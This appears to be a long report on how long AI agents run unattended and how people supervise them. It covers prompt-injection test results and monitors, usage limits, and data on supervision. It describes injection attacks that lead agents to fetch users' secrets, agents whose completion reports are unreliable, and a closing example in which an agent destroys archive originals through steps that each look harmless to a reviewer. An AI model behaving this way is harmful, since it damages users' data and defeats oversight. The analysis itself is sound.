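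OpenAI tested Operator on 31 such scenarios, each of which had worked against an earlier version of the model. Without safeguards, the model fell for 62% of them. Further training and other changes to the model reduced this to 23%, and OpenAI considered only one of the remaining cases truly concerning.

OpenAI also added a monitor, a separate model that pauses the agent when it detects a suspected injection on the screen. It caught all but one of 77 attacks in a test set, and it wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. That is about one in 300, which sounds negligible, but a long run shows the agent many screens. If false alarms were independent, a run of 200 harmless screens would have a

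1 − (1 − 46/13,704)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.49

chance of at least one unnecessary pause. False alarms probably cluster on particular sites, so the true figure for most runs would be lower.

ChatGPT agent ignored 95% of irrelevant instructions on a page, compared with 82% for the first Operator. It resisted only 67% of attacks that tried to make it fetch sensitive information, compared with 75% for the later Operator model. These tests measured the model without the monitors and confirmations around it. OpenAI described confirmations and watch mode as "speed bumps" for attackers. If the user is present, they provide a chance to notice that an agent looking for hotels has started searching the user's email for a reset code.

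Prompt injection remained a problem in 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed against attacks made directly in chat, but attacks succeeded more often when they came through tools and outside content. A hostile hotel review would reach an agent as outside content.

### Why browser runs stayed short

The Lisbon trip involves two bookings. If each needs a sign-in, a card entry and a confirmation, the agent stops six times. Suppose it does 25 minutes of work in total, including 12 minutes of comparing prices before the first stop, and the user takes 20 minutes to respond each time. The trip then takes

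25 + 6 × 20 = 145 minutes,

but the agent never works for more than 12 minutes without her. Meanwhile the airline's site may have logged her out or raised the fare.

A programmer can let a coding agent work on a separate copy of the code for ten hours and review everything before merging it, which leaves the risky step until the end. On the web, an agent often has to sign in before it can do much, and each purchase takes effect immediately, so an agent that saved all its questions for the evening would not have made any bookings by then.

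Handoffs are only part of the explanation, because the tasks were also short and the agents unreliable. When OpenAI offered Operator's model to developers in March 2025, it recommended the model for "short, repetitive tasks" in a browser and advised human oversight elsewhere. The model scored 38.1% on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use. Automated tasks in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, tended to stop after a few minutes, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026), so more patient users wouldn't have turned them into day-long runs.

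### Fewer stops in 2026

ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI launched on July 9, 2026, is meant to work for much longer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) says it can stay with a project "for hours if needed". Its cloud browser runs on a remote computer and at first avoided most handoffs by restricting what the agent could do. According to the July version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent works only on public pages, and the task stops if a site requires a sign-in or a payment, so it could have found the Lisbon flight but not bought it.

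OpenAI added sign-in on August 25, according to Notebookcheck. The agent pauses and shows the user a secure form, which sends the password to the remote browser without passing it through the model. Another model first checks the request for signs of phishing. The user stays signed in for later tasks until the session expires, so sign-in, which used to interrupt every run, may now interrupt only the first.

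The current version of the guide also reverses the old rule about watching and doesn't mention watch mode. OpenAI says the agent can keep working after users close the computer or turn off their phone, and that it pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. By default the agent asks before it opens a new website, but users can have it check addresses itself or, against OpenAI's advice, allow every site. None of these settings removes the confirmation for a booking or payment.

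In practice, websites still interrupted the work. MacStories' reviewer tried the feature the day after sign-in arrived for *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*. It didn't work at all in Safari on a Mac, where the agent sometimes asked the reviewer to take over a frozen browser window. On an iPhone, one site worked smoothly, but on another the reviewer had to take over to solve several CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated visitors.

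Anthropic leaves more of the choice to the user. Its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes for the browser extension, which resemble Claude Code's Manual, auto and bypassPermissions modes. The extension's Manual mode is stricter than Claude Code's because the agent asks before every action. A user who chose it for the Lisbon trip would have to approve each click of the price comparison, which OpenAI's agents have never required.

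OpenAI went further towards unattended work on September 29 with "dots", personal agents that run continuously on their own cloud computers. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026) says users can sort actions into those a dot may take alone, those that need approval and those it may never take. Dots also do research that nobody has asked for, but according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, OpenAI limits them to read-only tools for this work, so a dot can notice an unsent invoice by itself but can't send it.

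OpenAI added payments in November with ChatGPT Wallet. The user saves a card once and approves each purchase with her face or fingerprint, and neither the agent nor the shop receives the card number. With saved sign-ins and a saved card, the agent in the Lisbon booking would stop twice instead of six times. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you* reports that OpenAI plans to let users set spending limits and approve some purchases in advance, which could remove the remaining two stops.

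Sellers may still refuse purchases by agents. Delta and United Airlines ban them, as Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) notes, so users would have to buy tickets from either airline themselves.

### Computer use behind a locked screen

OpenAI also let Codex operate ordinary programs on a user's Mac, but at first only while the screen was unlocked. OpenAI's *Use your computer with Codex* warns that if the Mac locks during a task, "the activity will stop". Most computers lock themselves after a few idle minutes, so a user could easily end a run by accident by stepping away.

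In May 2026 OpenAI removed this limit, letting users send Codex a task from their phone and have it operate apps on a Mac with the screen off and locked, as MacRumors reported in *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026).

According to OpenAI's *Computer Use*, Codex can briefly unlock a Mac when a task needs an app, if the user has enabled this feature. Codex installs a plug-in that takes part in the Mac's unlocking process, and checks that the request belongs to an active, trusted turn before unlocking the Mac. It covers every display while the Mac is unlocked so that nobody nearby can read the user's messages. If someone touches the keyboard or mouse, Codex locks the Mac again and can't unlock it until the user has done so by hand.

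These precautions protect the Mac from other people, but not from mistakes by the agent, which can click and type in any app the user has allowed. Codex asks before it first uses an app, but the user can choose "Always allow". OpenAI says only that Codex "may" ask before sensitive or disruptive actions, a weaker promise than it makes for bookings in the cloud browser. Codex can't approve the Mac's security prompts or log in as an administrator. It also can't click or type in a terminal, because that could let it get around its other restrictions.

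OpenAI's advice on supervision fits poorly with locked mode, which people use because they are away from the Mac. OpenAI tells users to "stay present" for payments, passwords and account settings, and to avoid tasks involving secrets unless they can approve each step. Users can answer Codex's questions by phone, but OpenAI doesn't explain whether that counts as being present. Someone sitting at the Mac can't supervise much better, because the screen shows only a notice that Codex is using the computer. A colleague who suspects a problem can press a key to interrupt the agent but can't see what it was doing.

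## Usage limits and the cost of continuous running

Even an agent that never crashes or waits for approval can stop when its owner reaches the subscription's usage limit. Many programmers pay a flat monthly fee for their coding agent. A flat fee suits customers who pause between requests, but a script can keep restarting an agent all night.

An agent uses computing power for every hour it works, so a flat fee covers the developer's costs only if most customers use far less than they could. Suppose a plan costs $200 a month and each hour of an agent's work costs the developer $2. A programmer who uses an agent for 80 hours a month costs $160. One who leaves it running all month uses 720 hours, which cost $1,440. If one subscriber in 20 does this, the average cost per subscriber is

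0.95 × $160 + 0.05 × $1,440 = $224

and the plan loses money. The developer could raise the price to $230, but the light users would have the best reason to leave, and the average cost would then rise again.

### Anthropic's weekly limits

Anthropic's *About Claude's Max Plan Usage*, a help page from spring 2025, describes an allowance that reset every five hours. The Max plan cost $100 or $200 a month and nominally offered five or 20 times the usage of the $20 Pro plan. A five-hour limit restricts bursts of use much more than total use. Someone who works from 9:00 to 17:00 five days a week starts two of these windows a day, or ten a week, while a script that restarts the agent whenever the allowance returns can use 33 windows a week.

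On July 28, 2025, Anthropic announced that it would keep this limit and add weekly ones from August 28, one on all use and another on only Claude Opus 4, its most powerful model at the time. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that some customers were running Claude Code "continuously in the background, 24/7". One customer had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan". *Claude Code weekly rate limits*, posted on the forum Hacker News by thebestmoshe, reproduces Anthropic's email to subscribers, in which the company also blamed people who shared accounts or resold access. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect less than 5% of subscribers.

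KnowTechie's *Anthropic rolls out weekly limits for Claude users* lists the hours that Anthropic told customers to expect. A week has 168 hours, so they convert as follows:

| Plan | Sonnet 4 per week | Agents that could run without pause | Opus 4 per week | Share of the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro, $20 | 40–80 hours | 0.2–0.5 | None listed | – |
| Max, $100 | 140–280 hours | 0.8–1.7 | 15–35 hours | 9–21% |
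| Max, $200 | 240–480 hours | 1.4–2.9 | 24–40 hours | 14–24% |

A $200 subscriber could therefore still keep at least one Sonnet 4 agent running day and night, but not an Opus 4 agent or a larger group of agents. The Opus allowance was enough for three to five seven-hour runs, the length Rakuten had reported. These figures are estimates, since Anthropic warned that large codebases and parallel agents would use up the allowance sooner. KnowTechie noticed that the plan, sold as 20 times Pro, offered only six times as many hours of Sonnet.

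A commenter in the thread, closewith, gives some idea of how one customer could consume tens of thousands of dollars' worth. He used Opus for about five hours a day, four days a week, with one agent at a time. A usage counter valued this at about $120 a day at API prices, the rates Anthropic charges developers who pay for each token. That is $24 an hour, and an agent running at the same rate for 30 days would use

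$24 × 24 × 30 = $17,280.

Two such agents would cost nearly $35,000. Anthropic's own costs were presumably lower than its API prices, but closewith, a subscriber on a $200 plan, had already run up $1,800 worth of usage that month without running anything overnight.

### Subscribers' objections

Several subscribers in thebestmoshe's thread disputed that heavy use was abuse. One compared the plan to an all-you-can-eat buffet, where a customer who eats a lot is only accepting the offer. Another replied that running Claude Code overnight was more like taking the leftovers home. A third, who often gave the agent a task and came back an hour later, asked whether napping in the meantime would count as gaming the system.

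Other users objected more to the lack of a usage meter than to the limit itself. They couldn't ration their allowance without knowing how much they had used, and a mistake could now lock them out for days instead of hours. One Pro subscriber ran out of a five-hour allowance in the middle of a compaction, and would have finished a small piece of work first if the remaining allowance had been visible. This was easy to fix, and Anthropic now displays usage and reset times in its settings.

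VentureBeat wrote that companies with long-running projects would reach the limits much faster. In its announcement, Anthropic called continuous uses "remarkable", said it wanted to enable them, and promised "other options" for long-running work. The only option it offered immediately was to buy more usage at API rates, as Engadget's *Anthropic is rate limiting Claude Code* reported. For closewith, an hour of work that had previously cost nothing extra would have cost $24.

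### Higher limits in 2026

Anthropic raised its usage limits when it had more computing capacity. In *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, it announced that it would use all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, more than 300 megawatts. The same day, it doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits and stopped reducing them at peak hours for Pro and Max customers. Dai (2026), writing for the software company Verdent, gives the date as May 6.

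The five-hour and weekly limits affect an overnight run differently. Suppose an agent uses up its five-hour allowance in two hours, and a script restarts it at each reset. Between 18:00 and 9:00 it gets three windows and works for six hours. With twice the allowance it works for 12 hours, but if the weekly limit stays the same, it reaches that limit after half as many nights.

A week later Anthropic raised the weekly limits for Claude Code by 50%. It first planned to end the increase in mid-July, then extended it to July 19 (Anthropic, *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion*, 2026) and later to August 31 (Anthropic, *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion*, 2026). Saini (2026), in *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans*, reported a permanent 25% increase from September 14. If the 25% applies to the standard limits, customers ended up with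 weekly limits a quarter higher than in April but a sixth lower than during the summer.

Anthropic set tighter limits on Claude Fable 5, the model it promoted for the longest runs. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*, the company had planned to remove Fable 5 from subscriptions. Instead, from July 20, it let Max customers spend up to half their allowance on the model. Pro customers received a single $100 credit and then had to pay API prices. The Decoder thinks competition from OpenAI's cheaper GPT-5.6 Sol prompted the change, but Anthropic said only that demand had been hard to manage.

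### Scripts and other companies' harnesses

A subscriber can also use Claude through a third-party harness, or start Claude Code from a script with the command `claude -p`. Either method makes it easy to run Claude continuously. Anthropic states in its terms that the advertised limits "assume ordinary, individual usage".

In spring 2026 the company tried to separate this automated use from the rest. Particle.news' *Anthropic Carves Out Monthly Agent SDK Credits for Programmatic Claude Use* mentions that third-party tools were cut off in April and describes a plan to restore access through a separate monthly credit, which would also have covered scripts and agents built with Anthropic's software kit. The credit was worth $20 on Pro and $100 or $200 on Max, and users who ran out would have had to pay API rates or wait. At $24 an hour, $200 buys just over eight hours of work a month, so the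 plan would have ended continuous running on a subscription.

Anthropic paused the plan on June 15, before any changes took effect. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) states that scripts and third-party apps "still draw from your subscription limits". That wording fits poorly with a complete cutoff in April, so Anthropic may have blocked only some tools or sign-in methods.

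In October Anthropic added API credits to its Max, Ultra and Team plans without removing any existing benefits. Customers can spend the credits on the hosted Managed Agents service or on their own agents. Willison reports that the credits are worth the same as the subscription price, and that OpenAI matched the offer later that month.

### Metering at Cursor, GitHub and OpenAI

In 2025, Cursor replaced a cap of 500 requests with limits on use over time, according to a post in the forum thread *I don't really get ULTRA Plan*. The post said most customers would never notice the new limits, but those with background agents would probably reach them quickly. Cursor offered these customers the more expensive Ultra plan. But in *Ultra Question / Background agents*, an Ultra subscriber reported that Cursor would not start a background agent until he turned on usage-based billing and raised his spending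 limit.

GitHub limited "premium requests" on Copilot, its coding assistant. Two users in the Hacker News thread said the limit had made them anxious about every request, and one said his productive use had "dropped like a brick". Copilot displayed the running total, which Claude Code did not do at the time, so seeing the total did not remove these users' reluctance to use requests.

OpenAI moved Codex to token-based billing in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* (2026). The article estimates that a $200 Codex subscription still provided $5,000 to $6,000 worth of usage at API prices. It also reports that OpenAI employee Peter Steinberger's team of three ran about 100 Codex agents on an open-source project. In 30 days the agents made 7.6 million requests and used 603 billion tokens. That is about 79,000 tokens per request,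 which is consistent with a harness that resends the history each time. OpenAI covered the $1.3 million bill. Steinberger said it would have been about $300,000 without a faster, more expensive mode, which is still about $100 per agent per day.

### The limits now in force

By November 2026, Anthropic had renamed its largest individual plan Ultra and removed the five-hour limit for Ultra customers with verified accounts. Menow's *Claude supprime la limite de cinq heures pour certains abonnés* notes that this lets them work through a long session without a break but does not increase their weekly allowance.

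| Plan | Five-hour limit | Weekly limit | Separate weekly limit for Fable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | Yes | Yes | None listed |
| Max, $100 | Five times Pro's | Five times Pro's | Yes |
| Ultra | None for verified accounts | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* gives the plan's usage allowance only as a multiple of Pro's, so customers can no longer convert it into hours as they could in 2025. Anthropic also reserves the right to change the limits and doesn't guarantee uninterrupted service.

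Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans* explains that if a customer reaches the usage limit with usage credits turned on, work continues at API rates until the credits run out or spending reaches a monthly cap, which the customer can set to "unlimited". If credits are turned off, the agent stops until the next reset. The cap covers everything the customer runs, unlike a token budget in a goal command, which limits one job.

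For an unattended run, a spending cap may be the only safeguard against a large bill. If an agent uses up the subscription's allowance at 2 a.m. and continues at $24 an hour, it will have spent $168 by 9 a.m. Anthropic displays a notice when it starts charging, but a customer who leaves an agent running overnight probably won't see it until morning.

### What OpenAI's researchers spend

OpenAI's own researchers use agents on a scale that no subscription would cover. These figures value each researcher's daily use at API prices:

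| 2026 | Median researcher | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| August | Over $600 | Over $7,000 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

The August figures come from a September report by OpenAI (2026), the September ones from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026), and the October ones from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). At 250 working days a year, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 a year. If a $200 Codex subscription still provided $5,000 to $6,000 of usage, the median researcher would use up a month's worth in about two days.

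OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, so the real cost is lower. Part of the increase may come from researchers switching to more expensive models. Willison guesses that spending rose sharply in late July because staff had gained access to GPT-6 Astra, which costs customers $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. But the agents' running time per researcher also grew 11-fold, and more than 10% of researchers ran at least 16 agents at once, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

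OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These answers suggest that researchers don't regard most of this use as waste, although it is easier to give something up hypothetically than in practice.

### Whether limits shortened runs

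A weekly limit mainly reduces how many long runs a customer can have. Even the smallest Opus allowance on the $200 plan in 2025 covered a 24-hour run. The five-hour limit was more likely to interrupt a single run, and Anthropic has since doubled it for most customers and removed it for some. None of the announcements compares run lengths before and after a change, so the evidence about customers' behaviour is indirect.

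Usage limits appear to have moved the most valuable long runs to metered billing. Anthropic, Cursor and OpenAI all let customers pay for more usage, and most of the "other options" Anthropic eventually provided, including Managed Agents and API credits, charge by consumption. A company that saves months of work with an 11-day run will probably pay for the tokens.

Users are more likely to have stopped runs that were worthwhile only because extra hours were free. In thebestmoshe's thread, benterix described using Claude Code almost exclusively overnight. He wrote precise instructions in the evening and checked the results in the morning. The work usually went wrong, so he corrected the instructions and started again. Under a flat fee, he lost only the time it took to rewrite the instructions when a run failed. At $24 an hour, an eight-hour attempt costs $192, and if one in three succeeds,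 each success costs $576 on average. A programmer paying that would have good reason to try shorter runs first or supervise the long ones.

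## How long agents run in practice and how users supervise them

Runs of many hours are rare in ordinary use. The most detailed public evidence comes from a study Anthropic published in February 2026. In Claude Code, its own product, Anthropic could follow whole sessions, time every turn and see when users stepped in. It also randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build agents, but it could examine each of those calls only in isolation. To protect privacy, Anthropic had Claude classify the conversations instead of having researchers read them. Claude judged, for example, how complex each task was and whether a person was taking part.

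### The longest turns

The median turn of about 45 seconds hardly changed over the months of the study, and neither did most of the distribution below the 99th percentile. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes at the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. A programmer who starts 40 turns every working day would see a turn that long about once every five weeks.

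From mid-January the figure fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that newcomers changed the mix of users, as the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and that people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. Those hobby projects may also have inflated the earlier peak.

Anthropic notes that the figure rose smoothly. If better models alone had caused the increase, turns should have jumped in length with each new model. Anthropic therefore thinks it also contributed that heavy users came to trust the agent and gave it more ambitious tasks, and that the product improved.

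The smooth curve is only modest evidence for this. Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, and customers don't all switch models on launch day, so even a sudden improvement would look gradual. Better models can also shorten turns by doing the same work faster.

### Whether agents could do more than users let them

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. As evidence, it cites the smooth rise and its own staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

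That result fits an overhang, but it would also appear if the models had improved and staff had less to correct. To show that agents have unused capacity, researchers would need to give them more freedom on comparable tasks and find that they still succeed. The gap between Claude Code's 45-minute turns and METR's time horizon of nearly five hours does not prove an overhang either, because the two figures measure different things.

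The writer Naam interprets the gap the opposite way in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google shows agents managing much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. If he is right, many turns are short because the agent can't usefully go further, and users who limit its autonomy have judged its abilities correctly.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes a small experiment that gave agents more freedom. Researchers set agents to work on the questions behind two unpublished papers, with six days and a budget of thousands of dollars. The original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. Each agent abandoned its most ambitious aims within the first day and stopped with hours left and more than half of its API budget unspent. The experiment produced only two papers, and the authors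 who judged them knew that agents had written them. Open-ended research is also harder to check than most programming, so an overhang seems more likely in work like the port of Bun, which has a large test suite.

### What experienced users do

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of sessions with full auto-approval, compared with over 40% for those with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

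Anthropic sees these trends as a change in how users supervise agents. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which Anthropic takes as a sign of "active monitoring".

There are less reassuring ways to get the same numbers. Longer turns give users more time to interrupt, so a rate per turn can rise without anyone paying closer attention. If a user interrupts 5% of turns and then starts giving the agent jobs that take twice as long, the same attentiveness would produce interruptions in

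1 − 0.95² ≈ 10%

of turns, slightly more than the increase Anthropic found. Anthropic itself notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

The reasons for interrupting are also mixed. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, and in the same proportions, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in about 3% of their turns. A user who interrupts because the agent is slow is present but may not be checking its work.

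The two groups may also be different kinds of people. The auto-approval figures cover only users who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been willing to delegate from the start. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the shift may only reflect users finding the setting they wanted.

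Users may also be reviewing less carefully. A turn without an interruption looks the same in this data whether the user read every line or was away. How often users stop an agent that is making a serious mistake would be a better measure of supervision, but Anthropic's interruption rate doesn't show this. Still, users who give up approval prompts may lose little protection, since testers in Anthropic's later experiment approved many dangerous commands.

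Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, and should instead ask whether people can notice problems and intervene. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default in its own product, so many new users skip the step-by-step approval stage that the February study observed.

### Questions from the agent

Claude Code also stops to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches. In 13%, the request was vague or incomplete, and in 12%, the agent lacked a password or other access.

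Anthropic counts these clarifying questions as a form of oversight, though it concedes that some may be unnecessary or badly timed. Kilo turns them off during a goal, which removes the kind of check that was most common on complex work in Claude Code.

### Safeguards and irreversible actions

On the public API, 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of tool calls. Only 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

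A small share per action can add up over a long run. An agent that made 200 tool calls at the average rate would take

200 × 0.008 = 1.6

irreversible actions. In reality such actions probably cluster in certain jobs, so a refactor might include none and a customer-service run dozens.

People were less involved in harder tasks. They took part in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Both percentages are upper bounds because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. For instance, it could mistake a message that an agent was moderating for a user's instruction. However, customers may have reviewed work later, outside Anthropic's view.

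The study is also limited to one developer's models, and Anthropic couldn't tell real actions from tests, which probably account for several of the riskiest groups of tool calls. Agents that make many calls also count for more in the sample. Software engineering supplied nearly half of the calls, but coding agents may make up a smaller share of all agents in use, because a coding agent can edit files hundreds of times in one job. The Decoder based its headline, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, on the share of calls.

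The turn lengths come only from interactive sessions, so the study leaves out some of the longest unattended runs, such as those by a script that restarts Claude Code all night.

### Jellyfish's data on Claude Code

*AI Agent Autonomy*, by Jellyfish Research, analyses Claude Code records from customers of Jellyfish, a company that measures the productivity of software teams. The median run lasted one minute, the 99th percentile was 27 minutes and the 99.9th was 94 minutes. One minute is the shortest length the method can record, so the median is consistent with Anthropic's 45 seconds.

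The longest turns in Jellyfish's data are about twice as long as those in Anthropic's study. The data runs into spring 2026, when customers had newer models, and it covers companies rather than everyone who uses the product. Jellyfish also didn't separate scripted sessions from interactive ones, so its figures may include some of the overnight runs that Anthropic left out.

Jellyfish's chart gives only weak support for its claim that the new model Claude Opus 4.7 extended the longest turns. The 99.9th percentile turn length for Opus 4.7 rose above 150 minutes soon after people adopted it, but by late April it had settled near 90, within the 70 to 100 minute range where Opus 4.6 had stayed. Users seem to have tested the new model's limits for a few weeks and then returned to runs of the usual length.

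Some of the longest turns also contained little work. In a small sample that Jellyfish examined, one agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for automated tests. Another resumed every ten minutes to check something and produced no output.

Jellyfish's supervision figures are hard to compare across turns of different lengths. Jellyfish defines supervision as the share of a turn during which the user is active, and calls it low at 30% or less. By this measure, 83% of the longest turns had low supervision, compared with 9% of turns below the 90th percentile. A minute of typing is half of a two-minute turn and about 1% of a 94-minute one, so the share would fall as turns got longer even if users did just as much. The measure also doesn't count time a user spends watching in silence.

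Long turns with low supervision added about 11,800 lines of code on average, roughly 11 times as many as long turns with high supervision. Jellyfish can't tell whether users in the highly supervised turns hindered the agent, stepped in because it was in trouble, or had chosen work that needed less code. The longest turns also produced about 20 times as many commits as turns below the 90th percentile in length. Since the longest turns lasted at least 94 minutes, the agent probably produced fewer commits per minute in them than in shorter turns.

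### Who decides what

Users exercise much of their control over an agent through their instructions, in addition to approvals and interruptions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) examined about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed them to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as done. The agent made about 80% of the decisions on how to do the work.

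A typical session had about four turns, and the agent took around ten actions per prompt. It took about five per prompt for users who seemed to be novices in the subject and 12 for those who seemed to be experts, and the pattern held when Anthropic compared similar kinds of work. Firm evidence, such as passing tests, confirmed success in 15% of novices' sessions and 28 to 33% of sessions with users rated intermediate or higher.

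Expertise here means knowledge of the task, not programming skill. An accountant who tells the agent exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert even if she has never written code. She is also better able to notice a wrong result at the end of a long run. But Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so users may have looked more expert when their sessions went smoothly.

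The later study doesn't update the turn lengths, and it again leaves out scripted use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity.

### Two weeks at Asana and two days at Monks

Asana's *We migrated off Enzyme in 2 weeks* (2026) gives an unusually full account of supervision during a long project. Asana, a work-management software company, began replacing Enzyme, an outdated library for testing its website code, in 2022. Before Codex agents finished the job, the company still expected to need about five more years. Up to four agents worked at once, each on a different folder, on a machine that the team kept from sleeping. Their whole prompt was a five-sentence /goal command. Asana also tried tickets, a running notes file, sub-agents and a longer prompt, but almost all of these made the results worse. The agents may have had little use for notes because the codebase already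 held examples to copy and each converted file could be tested by itself.

An engineer checked progress twice a day and reviewed every proposed change, according to OpenAI's *Asana cleared 5 years of engineering work in 2 weeks with Codex* (2026). If the checks came at 9:00 and 18:00, four agents could do up to

4 × 15 = 60

hours of work between the evening check and the next morning's.

The project still took about a week and a half of engineering time over two calendar weeks. For one engineer, that would be about three quarters of the available working hours, far more than two quick looks a day. Asana says people had to intervene most often because tools were slow and unreliable, including an automated code check that sometimes took more than ten minutes. Some internal guides also misdirected agents by still recommending Enzyme.

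Models and infrastructure cost about $12,000. OpenAI compares this with $6 million for the previous staffing plan, but Asana calls that figure a rough estimate for a larger job that included better test coverage and other repairs. The two companies are partners, and neither reports how many of the agents' changes the engineer rejected.

Wesley ter Haar, chief AI officer of S4 Capital's advertising agency Monks, makes a bolder but less detailed claim in Digiday's *At S4 Capital’s Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days*. He says coding agents worked for 36 to 48 hours while "not making mistakes". Most of this work is on the agency's own software. Staff write the requirements first, then the agents divide up the work, test the code against those requirements and review one another's changes.

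Ter Haar doesn't explain how Monks established that there were no mistakes. Agents that check each other against the same document can all miss a requirement that the staff forgot to write down. Some of the agency's clients want more control and have asked for a register of every agent where they can switch each one on or off, see its spending and rate its work. Monks is discussing whether to slow its staff down on purpose, because people are tempted to let an agent "just go do it" instead of thinking a problem through.

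### Research tasks at OpenAI

Asana and Monks each describe projects that went well, while OpenAI has published success rates for all the tasks its researchers delegated to agents. In September 2026, it reported that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

The success rates in OpenAI's November report cover only work that agents completed on their own:

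| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The two reports together allow a rough estimate of how much supervision helped. In March, agents completed 13% of longer tasks alone. If those made up less than half of all successes, then agents succeeded at more than 26% of longer tasks once people helped. Human steering would then have at least doubled the number of successful tasks, provided OpenAI classified them the same way both times.

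Success rates vary widely around the average, depending on the kind of work. Agents succeeded on their own in 79% of cases when monitoring a model's training and 35% when launching it. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models train.

Because of these differences, the change in delegation that OpenAI warned about could have raised the overall rate. As an illustration, take a team that delegates only monitoring, with a 79% success rate, and code for running models, with 25%. If monitoring grows from a fifth of its requests to a half, the overall rate rises from

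0.2 × 79% + 0.8 × 25% ≈ 36% to 0.5 × 79% + 0.5 × 25% = 52%

without any improvement in the agents.

Anthropic's nearest equivalent is a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "led", meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), that share was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. In one example, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to put the repair into use.

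OpenAI's researchers can't watch their agents closely at the present scale. By October each had an average of 45.6 agent-hours of work per calendar day. Someone who spent an eight-hour day doing nothing but supervision could give each of those hours

8 × 60 / 45.6 ≈ 10.5 minutes.

Users therefore have to do much of the checking after the agent reports that it has finished, and that report isn't always reliable. TechRadar notes that apparently completed assignments can contain mistakes that take people substantial work to correct. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that researchers also complained of "AI slop", which they have to review closely before using it in larger experiments.

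## Monitoring whole runs after failures in 2026

Approval prompts, and the classifiers that increasingly answer them, apply to one action at a time. Over a long run, a series of actions can do damage even if each one looks harmless by itself.

Suppose a small museum asks an agent to make its photo archive take up less space, but to keep every original at full quality. Over an afternoon the agent takes these four steps, with hundreds of other actions in between:

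| Step | What a reviewer of that step sees | Effect on the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Make a smaller copy of each photograph | New files, with the old ones untouched | None yet |
| Give the copies the same names as the originals | Ordinary renaming in a new folder | The two sets now look alike |
| Where a name appears twice, delete the older file | Removal of duplicates | The originals go to the trash |
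| Empty the trash | Freeing space, as the museum asked | The originals are gone |

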